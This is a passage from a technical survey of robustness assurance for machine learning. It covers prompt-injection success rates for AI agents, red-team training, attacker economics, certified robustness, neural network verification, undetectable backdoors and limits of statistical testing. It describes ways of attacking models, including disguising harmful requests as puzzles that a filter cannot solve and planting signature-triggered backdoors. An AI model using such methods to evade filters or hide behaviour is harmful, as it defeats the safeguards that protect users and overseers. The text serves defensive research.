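In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and compared it to scams on the web. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses before criminals do. The company then trains the agent against the attacks this attacker finds. Its stated aim is to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*). This is a more modest claim than preventing attacks, and one that OpenAI could support with evidence.

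Anthropic published much better figures for its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with two extra safeguards switched on, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.7 per cent. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

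These are large improvements on the rates above 90 per cent in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but the attacks and systems were different. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of independent attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Real attackers do not sample at random, may try more than 15 times, and can choose among many targets. If the 2 per cent rate held in practice, a criminal who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 companies could expect to succeed against about 20 of them.

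*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a score for OpenAI's newer model that would mean a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent. Cross took the score from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's documentation, so it deserves less weight than a figure from OpenAI itself.

Training a model on more automatically discovered attacks does not necessarily make it more robust. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, in which researchers ran two attack tools against the same small language model on 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three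 new attacks. Under the most successful new attack, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed on 11.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the sample was only forty tasks, which the researchers chose because the original model was weak on them. But they saw the same pattern in three of four such comparisons. They think that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains open to others. A vendor's statement that its assistant has survived thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how many different kinds of attack these included.

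The researchers' own training method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than half a per cent of the time, on average, against models trained this way. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on as many as 10 per cent of the 40 hard tasks. Training on more varied attacks evidently helps, but the gap between static and adaptive tests remained.

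### The asymmetry argument and the attacker's costs

Many security researchers conclude that attackers of learned systems have a built-in advantage. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker needs only one input that works, whereas a defender who claims robustness must show that no such input exists.
2. There are far too many possible inputs to test, and nobody can read a model's parameters well enough to rule out the untested ones.
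3. The defender commits to a defence first, and the attacker can study or probe it before acting.
4. Failed attempts cost the attacker little, so he can keep trying.

If the first two premises are true, testing alone can never establish that a model is robust. If the other two are also true, a motivated attacker is likely to get through.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one success. This is a matter of logic and applies equally to door locks and hand-written programs. Programmers can nevertheless rule out buffer overflows by using a language that checks every write, because an exact rule covers all the cases at once. Learned systems are different because no method yet proves their behaviour across all cases. A sufficiently general method of proof would remove this difference.

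The third premise is a convention of security engineering, whose practitioners assume that attackers will learn how a system works. This is prudent because secrets leak, but it often overstates what an attacker knows. The fourth premise is an economic claim, and critics have challenged it most strongly.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reply that attackers have budgets and choose the cheapest method that works. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In one month the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these simply differed from anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the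 others and found tricks that had been in use for decades.

They also point out that a real attacker has to beat a whole system. Facebook's spam defences, for example, have several layers that combine learned models with other techniques. The first layers block high-volume activity such as repeated probing, and the system delays its response, so spammers have trouble working out what gave them away. Researchers have mostly ignored the money and time an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three stated a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

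That omission can mislead, as a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector showed. The team that needed the fewest queries (attempts submitted to the detector) won. It used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted its solution first. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders can rarely access or query the model, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so gradient-based attacks are impractical. Expensive defences against them may therefore not be worthwhile.

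The reply successfully counters the idea that every theoretical attack is a practical danger, but it is less reassuring about whether the models are robust. The phishing pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain, so they would not have included an attack that caused a high-confidence error. Incident databases can also miss attacks, because victims may never learn why a detector passed a file. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence and say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

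An attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that one could make random changes, keep the best result and repeat. If decades-old tricks were enough to make a modern detector uncertain, the absence of sophisticated attacks may only mean that criminals have not needed them.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on the system. A malware author has to keep a program working while disguising it, and each attempt may expose his methods to the defenders. Someone attacking the email assistant only has to write ordinary sentences. If the assistant uses a commercial model, he can buy access to the same model and practise in private before sending anything. He may still need several tries against the real system, because he cannot see the developer's instructions or the other safeguards. David C suggests watching for failed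 attempts to use the assistant's tools, which could reveal an attack early.

Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. An assurance case can use such a defence if its claim describes the attacker. For example, a reviewer can test the claim that an attacker with no copy of the model, a limit of 500 submitted files and one week to work will get a harmful program past the whole system at most one time in 50. Skilled people would have to play the attacker, and their failure to beat that rate would support the claim without proving it. The claim would also need a date, because newer models may make the same attack easier.

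## What can be proved about a model, and what has been proved impossible

The defences described so far were supported only by test results, and stronger tests defeated most of them. A proof would be better evidence. If a model has certified robustness, no attacker can succeed within the proven range of input changes, however well they know the defence. Researchers can certify some real models in this way, and have also proved limits on what any method can do.

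### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote. To classify a picture, a program makes many copies of it and adds random noise to every number in each copy. It then runs the original classifier *f* on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. In symbols, the smoothed classifier *g* is

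g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

A small change to the picture barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the vote cannot change much either. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can change. Suppose there are two classes, and *f* assigns class A to at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. An attacker then moves the picture a distance ‖δ‖. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's move. Even then, class A keeps a share of at least

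Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Class A wins as long as its share stays above one half, which is true for every move shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ is 0.5 and p is at least 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 2.33 and the radius R is 1.16. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.5, class A keeps at least 91 per cent of the vote. A move of 1.0 leaves it with at least 63 per cent, and the vote cannot be tied until the move reaches 1.16. The same formula works for more than two classes if all the classes other than A are counted as one. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone, because for any longer move some classifier with the same vote share would change its answer.

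In practice, nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius it can prove. Even if all n copies agree, the program can conclude only that p is at least α^(1/n), at confidence 1 − α. With 100,000 copies and 99.9 per cent confidence, this lower bound is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. The same limit applies to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, even though its true radius is infinite.

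More copies raise the ceiling very slowly. To certify a radius of 2.5 with the same noise, all of some 24 million copies would have to agree. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to process 100,000 copies of one photograph, so 24 million would take more than seven hours at that speed. More noise also raises the ceiling, but it makes the picture harder to recognise. Their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show the cost:

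| Certified radius | Noise (σ) | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct, with proof, within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The certified figures come from 500 photographs, and each certificate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size photographs. It could do so because its theorem holds for classifiers of any size or design.

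These radii are small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who moves the photograph a distance of 1.16, spread evenly over all of these numbers, changes each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps on a computer screen. Changing every number by about 3 per cent of its range, as in the attacks on adversarially trained models described earlier, would move the photograph a distance of about 12, far more than any radius in the table.

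The guarantee also does not prevent an attacker from making changes inside the radius that cause the program to decline to answer. Cohen and colleagues offer a quick version for everyday use that takes 100 copies and 0.15 seconds and declines when the vote is close. An attacker who cannot change the winner can still push the vote towards a tie. If a smoothed malware detector sent such files to an analyst, the attacker could overwhelm the analyst with them.

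Smoothing is hard to apply to malware because random changes to a program's bytes usually break it, whereas random noise leaves a picture recognisable. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes, as well as negative results that researchers have proved about the method. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro point out that certification methods generally need a threat model based on distance, which limits the attacks they cover.

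### Verifying a network layer by layer

Neural network verification works on a network's parameters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the problem as taking a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and trying to show that none of those inputs leads to an unsafe output. For robustness, the inputs are all slightly changed versions of one picture, and the unsafe outputs are the wrong classes.

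Most verifiers work layer by layer, calculating upper and lower limits for each number the network computes. For example, a toy network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes a, the larger of 0 and x, and b, the larger of 0 and −x. Its output is a + b. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so adding their bounds puts the output between 0 and 2. The property is true, but this range is too wide to prove it, because it allows for a and b both being 1 when one of them is always 0. The verifier can prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is negative or zero, a is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is positive, b is 0 and the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

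Real verifiers also use shapes that represent how quantities depend on one another. A common one is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of several fixed directions. Tighter shapes reduce the need for splitting but take longer to compute.

Splitting units into cases makes verification slow. If 40 units each have two cases, there are more than a trillion combinations, although a good verifier can rule out many of them at once. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually incomplete. When such a verifier finds a proof, the property holds, but it may fail to prove a property that is true.

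### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares the leading tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

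The 94 per cent success rate is not an estimate of how often verification would work on a company's own model, because the competing teams vote on which groups of tasks enter the main track, and some proposers simplified their networks so that the tools could process them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous year's winner solved 2,575 tasks and produced 1,493 proofs. The tasks differed between the two years, so the increase does not cleanly measure progress. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the same in both years.

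Even that figure overstates what the tools can do, because the large classifier appeared in only 18 tasks, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The tasks for transformers, the type of network behind language models, used two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. These had two or three layers and classified only about 60 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times the size of the largest network in the competition and 13 million times the size of those transformers.

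Work on language models has covered only small parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies certification to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The certificates cover attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on, in the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers, but not the text the model produces.

Verification can be slow even when developers design a network for it. One group of competition tasks came from six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The best verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Accuracy also suffered. One of these classifiers was right on 57 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and provably right on 35 per cent when each colour value could change by up to about 3 per cent.

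An assurance case that relies on a verifier also needs evidence about the verifier, because it is a program and can contain bugs. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported, including one from the winner. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on a particular machine. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other people can check.

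Text adds a further difficulty because no continuous range of values connects one sentence to another. The pixel values of an image do vary continuously, so one calculation can cover a whole range of changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every text before it can guarantee the model's behaviour on all of them. To avoid this, it needs a set of texts with a compact description, such as a set of grammatical patterns, and a method that can process the whole set at once.

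### The specification problem

A proof shows that a model has the property somebody wrote down, which may differ from the one people care about. This is the specification problem, and a faster verifier would not solve it.

For some systems the gap is small. One long-standing group of VNN-COMP tasks uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft. Engineers can write a formula requiring, for example, that the network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Pilots and regulators can read that requirement and judge whether it is the right one.

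No one can write a comparable formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian", because it would have to identify every possible picture of a person in a street from pixel values alone. Researchers work around this by taking one picture that a person has labelled and proving that small changes to it don't change the model's answer. The proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it, not the next pedestrian the car meets. It also doesn't establish that the model can recognise pedestrians at all, because a model that labels every picture "pedestrian" would pass every such check on pictures of pedestrians.

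Another workaround uses a second model to define the inputs. In one group of competition tasks, one network generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether another network estimates that distance correctly. This lets the property refer to physical distance, which pixel values don't specify directly. But the proof covers only the scenes that the generator can produce, and the generator may show the vehicle at the wrong distance.

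The safeNLP tasks in the same competition apply this kind of approach to language. Their designers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated paraphrases of them. A language model converted each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained these points. The verifier then tried to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Even if the proof succeeds, the box can include points that correspond to no sentence or to a sentence with another meaning, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside it. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger model that produces the numbers.

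"A harmless reply" is even harder to define. A table of maximum drug doses helps a nurse and might help a poisoner, so the words alone don't determine whether the reply is harmless. A developer could train a second model to classify replies as harmful or harmless, and prove that it would classify all of the assistant's replies as harmless. The developer would still need separate evidence that those classifications are correct, including for replies that an attacker has chosen to cause errors.

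### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes making proof central to the safety of powerful AI systems. It argues that society already holds critical infrastructure to strict standards and should demand at least as much of equally critical AI systems. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe, instead of regulators or the public having to show that it is dangerous.

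The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

This design avoids some of the problems with verifying networks. The specification can concern effects in the world, such as the pressure in a pipe, so nobody has to describe every acceptable input or output of the model. The verifier also does not always have to analyse the whole network. If a system proposes a plan, verifying the plan may be enough, and the plan can be far simpler than the model that produced it.

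Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that people cannot model biology or human behaviour accurately enough for a proof about the model to guarantee much about reality. Even a flawless proof will not cover an attacker persuading a guard to open a door if the world model omits that possibility.

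In a drone example from VNN-COMP, the task is to prove that a learned controller keeps a simulated drone stable. To suit the verifiers, the designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and engineers would need flight tests or an error analysis to connect the proof to a real drone.

Supporters can reply that bridge builders also rely on imperfect models and use safety margins to allow for the errors. This is a good reply where the errors have known limits, as they often do in mechanics. It is weaker for an assistant that writes to strangers, because nobody knows how to bound the error in a model of how people will respond. The dispute is therefore partly about which systems the approach can cover. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it plausible that their approach can produce guarantees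 while remaining competitive with other AI systems. The competition results support such hopes for small controllers with measurable inputs, but not yet for general-purpose assistants.

### Theorems about accuracy, data and size

Several theorems suggest that robustness requires trade-offs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In an illustrative version, each input contains one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue matches the correct label, +1 or −1, in 95 per cent of cases. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 if the label is +1 or −0.03 if it is −1. A classifier that averages the weak clues is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

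An attacker who moves each weak clue by only 0.06 can reverse the sign of every weak clue's mean. An attacked input from class +1 then usually combines a strong clue for +1 with weak clues that point to −1. The same combination occurs naturally in class −1 when the strong clue is wrong. A classifier must rely on the weak clues in such cases to be highly accurate on ordinary data, so it will misclassify most attacked inputs.

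If the strong clue is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most δp ÷ (1 − p) under this attack. When p is 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99 per cent of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19 per cent of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right on 95 per cent of inputs, attacked or not.

The theorem proves that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can exist, but not that it exists for photographs or malware. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between pictures of different classes in standard collections. These distances were larger than the changes attackers usually make, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on these pictures. The loss of accuracy that developers see may therefore come from their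 training methods rather than the data.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared how many training examples a classifier needs for ordinary accuracy and for robustness. Each input in their data is a list of d numbers, and the inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. When the clouds have a suitable spread, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is highly accurate on ordinary inputs. Training one that also withstands changes of up to a fixed size in every number takes many more examples, whatever the learning method. The number needed grows roughly as the square root of d, so inputs with 100 times as many numbers would need about ten times as many examples.

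This theorem says that robustness requires more training examples, which developers can supply. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that most of the extra examples in this setting do not need labels. The number of extra examples also depends on the data and the type of model. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second kind of data, in which every number is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples, but no extra examples were needed when the classifier first rounded each number to the nearer of the two values.

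Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered the size of the model. They used the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If it is small, no small change to the input can have a large effect. Suppose a model with m parameters learns from n examples of d numbers each, and some of the labels contain random errors. If the model fits the training data so closely that it has memorised part of those errors, its Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

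√(nd ÷ m).

To keep the constant low, the number of parameters m must be about as large as n × d, whereas about n parameters can be enough just to fit the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so the formula suggests about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and the theorem also assumes that the inputs are spread out in a particular way and that the parameters are not extremely large.

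Under these assumptions, size is necessary for robustness, but the theorem does not show that it is sufficient. The theorem applies only to models that memorise the errors. A high Lipschitz constant means only that the output changes steeply somewhere, which may be far from any input the model will receive.

### Theorems about hidden behaviour and filters

Other theorems, from cryptography, concern what people can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a company that buys a model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier has built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret change to the input triggers.

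Their general construction uses digital signatures, which banks and software companies use to prove who sent a message. The supplier adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the supplier has chosen. Otherwise it behaves normally. Only someone with the supplier's secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of finding one that triggers the chosen answer.

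An engineer who reads the parameters might notice the added component. But for certain simple learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that even someone with all the parameters and training data cannot detect, provided that another mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. A supplier could deliver a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a small change to any input can reverse its answer. A verifier that certified the robust model but not the backdoored one would distinguish them, so no efficient verifier could reliably certify the robust model.

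The theorem does not imply that models from honest developers contain such backdoors. A company can still protect itself by training the model itself or having a trusted party control the training. It may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding noise to inputs, as smoothing does, which can destroy a trigger that depends on exact values. A proof that the output is constant around a particular input also holds for a model from a dishonest developer.

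*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that screen a user's text before it reaches the language model. Developers want filters to be fast and inexpensive to run, so a filter usually has much less computing power than the model. An attacker can exploit this difference by hiding a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model can solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter cannot solve it. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the filter cannot distinguish the disguised request from a harmless one.

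The proof shows that some language models cannot be protected by such a filter, but not that every current model will solve the necessary puzzles. The disguise also works only if some harmless requests look equally random. Otherwise, the filter could block every request that looks random. A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle too, but it would be about as expensive to run. Ball and colleagues also identify a setting in which no efficient filter can screen the model's outputs. They conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone. This follows if "safe" means that no harmful text ever gets through, and if the model itself will comply with any request. A filter could still stop most ordinary attackers.

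### Which claims the theorems defeat

An assurance case should not claim that testing has shown a model from an untrusted supplier to be free of backdoors, or that a filter using little compute will stop every harmful request to any model behind it. Neither is achievable in practice as long as the underlying cryptographic assumptions hold, and neither better test results nor more testing would change that. Guarding against a supplier's backdoors requires control over training. Harmful requests have to be addressed in the model itself or by limiting what it can do.

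The hardness of verification rules out a single tool that can quickly settle every question about every network. Developers can partly avoid this problem by training networks that are easier to verify, but doing so currently reduces accuracy and is limited to small models. The theorems on accuracy, data and size give reasons to expect that robustness requires more data and larger models. They do not disprove any claim about a particular real system, because nobody has shown that real data satisfy all of their assumptions.

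Certified robustness for large models facing realistic attacks is an open problem, not a proven impossibility. No theorem shows that a machine cannot recognise pedestrians reliably under small changes to a picture, and people can do it, so the task is possible. The specification problem is open in a more basic way, because researchers have not yet agreed on what they would have to prove to show that a reply is harmless.

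## Robustness when conditions change, and the limits of testing

A model can also fail when nobody is attacking it, because the data it receives in use may differ from the data its developers used. This difference is called distribution shift, or concept drift when it develops over time. The certificates described earlier cover only small changes to a known input, so they give little protection against distribution shift. Companies therefore rely mainly on tests, and statistics limits what tests can show.

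### How the data change

Let x be a file and y its correct label. The files that reach the malware detector follow a joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). P(x) changes when new sorts of file arrive, and P(y | x) changes when the correct label for an existing file changes. Rhode cites research showing that antivirus engines revise their verdicts on the same file over time. She also points out that many programs are unwanted but not strictly malicious, so a company may change which programs it counts as harmful even though the files are unchanged.

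A malware detector can become much less useful when the proportion of malicious files falls, even if its error rates on malicious and harmless files stay the same. Suppose a detector blocks 99 per cent of malicious files and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one file in ten is malicious, about 92 per cent of the files it blocks are malicious. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, that figure falls to about 9 per cent, and analysts spend most of their time on false alarms.

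An attacker chooses files because they get past the detector. Under drift, the files come from a new distribution but nobody has chosen them in this way, so an average miss rate is still meaningful, and the company can estimate it by labelling a random sample. Malware falls between the two, since its writers respond to detection tools in general as well as to particular products. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro note that several studies treat adversarial examples as extreme cases of unfamiliar inputs, and that adversarial training has also made models more robust to unfamiliar inputs that nobody designed as attacks.

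A model's high score on last year's malware is weak evidence that it will detect next year's, and a careless test can hide the difference in performance. If developers shuffle two years of files and hold back a tenth for testing, the model is trained on December's malware and then tested on malware from the January before. In service it will never have data from the future. Rhode lists this mistake, called data snooping, among the three most common in research on machine learning for security. Another is testing only on data from the same source and period as the training data. She advises against k-fold evaluation, which repeats the shuffled split several times, because it can cause data snooping. Splitting the files by date avoids the problem.

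Buyers can measure drift themselves. Rhode suggests getting an offline copy of a product, blocking its updates, and testing it on new samples as they appear. The samples should come from the buyer's own network, because a vendor can catch well-known malware with a simple list of signatures, and public collections may contain mainly files other tools have already identified. Developers can also leave one type of attack out of training and see whether the model detects it. These tests show how quickly performance has declined so far, but a new criminal technique may cause a much faster decline.

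### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two detectors can have the same test score and fail differently when conditions change. Suppose every malicious file in the collected data encrypts documents (a = 1) and bears the marks of a certain compression tool (b = 1), while harmless files do neither. A simple detector computes w₁a + w₂b and blocks the file if the sum exceeds 0.5. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both sort every file correctly, in training and in testing. If the attackers then switch to another compression tool, the detector with weights (1, 0) still catches all their files, while the one with weights (0, 1) catches none.

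Training does not favor the better detector. Since a and b are always equal in the data, the error depends only on the sum of the weights. Each training step therefore changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between them keeps its random starting value, and that value determines which detector the company gets.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. The team, mostly from Google, trained groups of models that differed only in random choices such as the starting values. The models in each group scored similarly on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests that imitated real-world changes, such as medical images from a type of camera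 absent from training.

More data of the usual kind does not fix underspecification, because files in which a and b always agree cannot separate the two detectors, however many there are. Developers need files in which the two features differ, and they have to think of that difference before they can look for such files. They can get a warning by training several copies of the detector from different starting points and comparing their answers on altered data. Disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the answers, but copies that agree may still all be wrong.

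### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A company can limit the damage from drift by noticing it early. The most direct method is to label a sample of recent files and check the detector's answers against the labels, but experts' time is expensive. Rhode describes cheaper methods that need no labels, including statistical tests for inputs unlike the training data, and change-point detection, which looks for when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. Because these methods examine only the inputs, they can detect a change in P(x) but not a change in P(y | x). For example, if the company bans a remote-control tool it used to allow, the correct label for the tool's files changes but the files do not, so these methods miss the change.

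In another method, called rejection, the detector declines to classify individual files that are unfamiliar and passes them to a person or a backup system. Some versions reject a file when the model's confidence is low, but Rhode warns that this works only if confidence falls as files become less familiar.

A common type of classifier may become more confident when a file is unlike its training data. It computes a score z by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results, then converts z into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 2.94 gives 95 per cent confidence that a file is harmless. Doubling every feature doubles the score to about 5.9 and raises confidence to 99.7 per cent, even though the resulting file might be unlike anything in the training data. Confidence depends on the file's distance from the boundary between the classes, not its distance from the nearest familiar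 example. Rhode says that measures of distance from known data may work better, and cites research that used them to detect drift in malware and network attacks.

Someone still has to choose the distance at which a file counts as unfamiliar. Rhode calls such hand-tuned settings "magic numbers" and considers them a weakness because a value that suits one problem usually does not suit another. If 100,000 ordinary files arrive each day and the threshold rejects 1 per cent of them, analysts receive 1,000 unnecessary files. A looser threshold might reduce that to 100, but more new malware would get through. The right balance depends on how much harm missed malware does compared with a delay, and the best threshold can change over time. Rhode accepts that a hand-tuned number may be reasonable if it avoids the cost of labelling. An assurance case that relies on such a threshold needs evidence that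 the threshold still works under current conditions.

### The rule of three

Testers often want to know what they can conclude from a run without failures. Suppose that each trial independently fails with probability p. The chance that n trials in succession all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

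Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. If the true rate were above this bound, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound, which would require an opinion about the rate before the tests.

To support the claim that the detector misses no more than one malicious file in 10,000, the company needs to test it on 30,000 independent malicious files with no misses. If the detector misses one, the company needs about 47,000 files in total. This is a lot of work, but a security company can do it.

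The most critical systems would take impractically long to test. Aviation authorities typically want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose an assessor has no initial opinion about a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for t hours without failing. In a standard Bayesian model, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of doing so for another year. To bring the probability of failure in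 the next hour down to one in a billion, it must already have run for about a billion hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and found that none of it could make up for this shortfall in testing for complex software.

The same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined a possible shortcut in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers could test each program in a manageable time and multiply the failure probabilities. But to demonstrate independence at that level, they would have to observe how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as the original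 test. Two learned models pose the same difficulty, since they may well fail on the same inputs if their training data is similar.

Neither paper is about AI, but the limits on testing matter more for learned models than for ordinary critical software, which has the other grounds for trust described earlier.

### What driverless cars have shown

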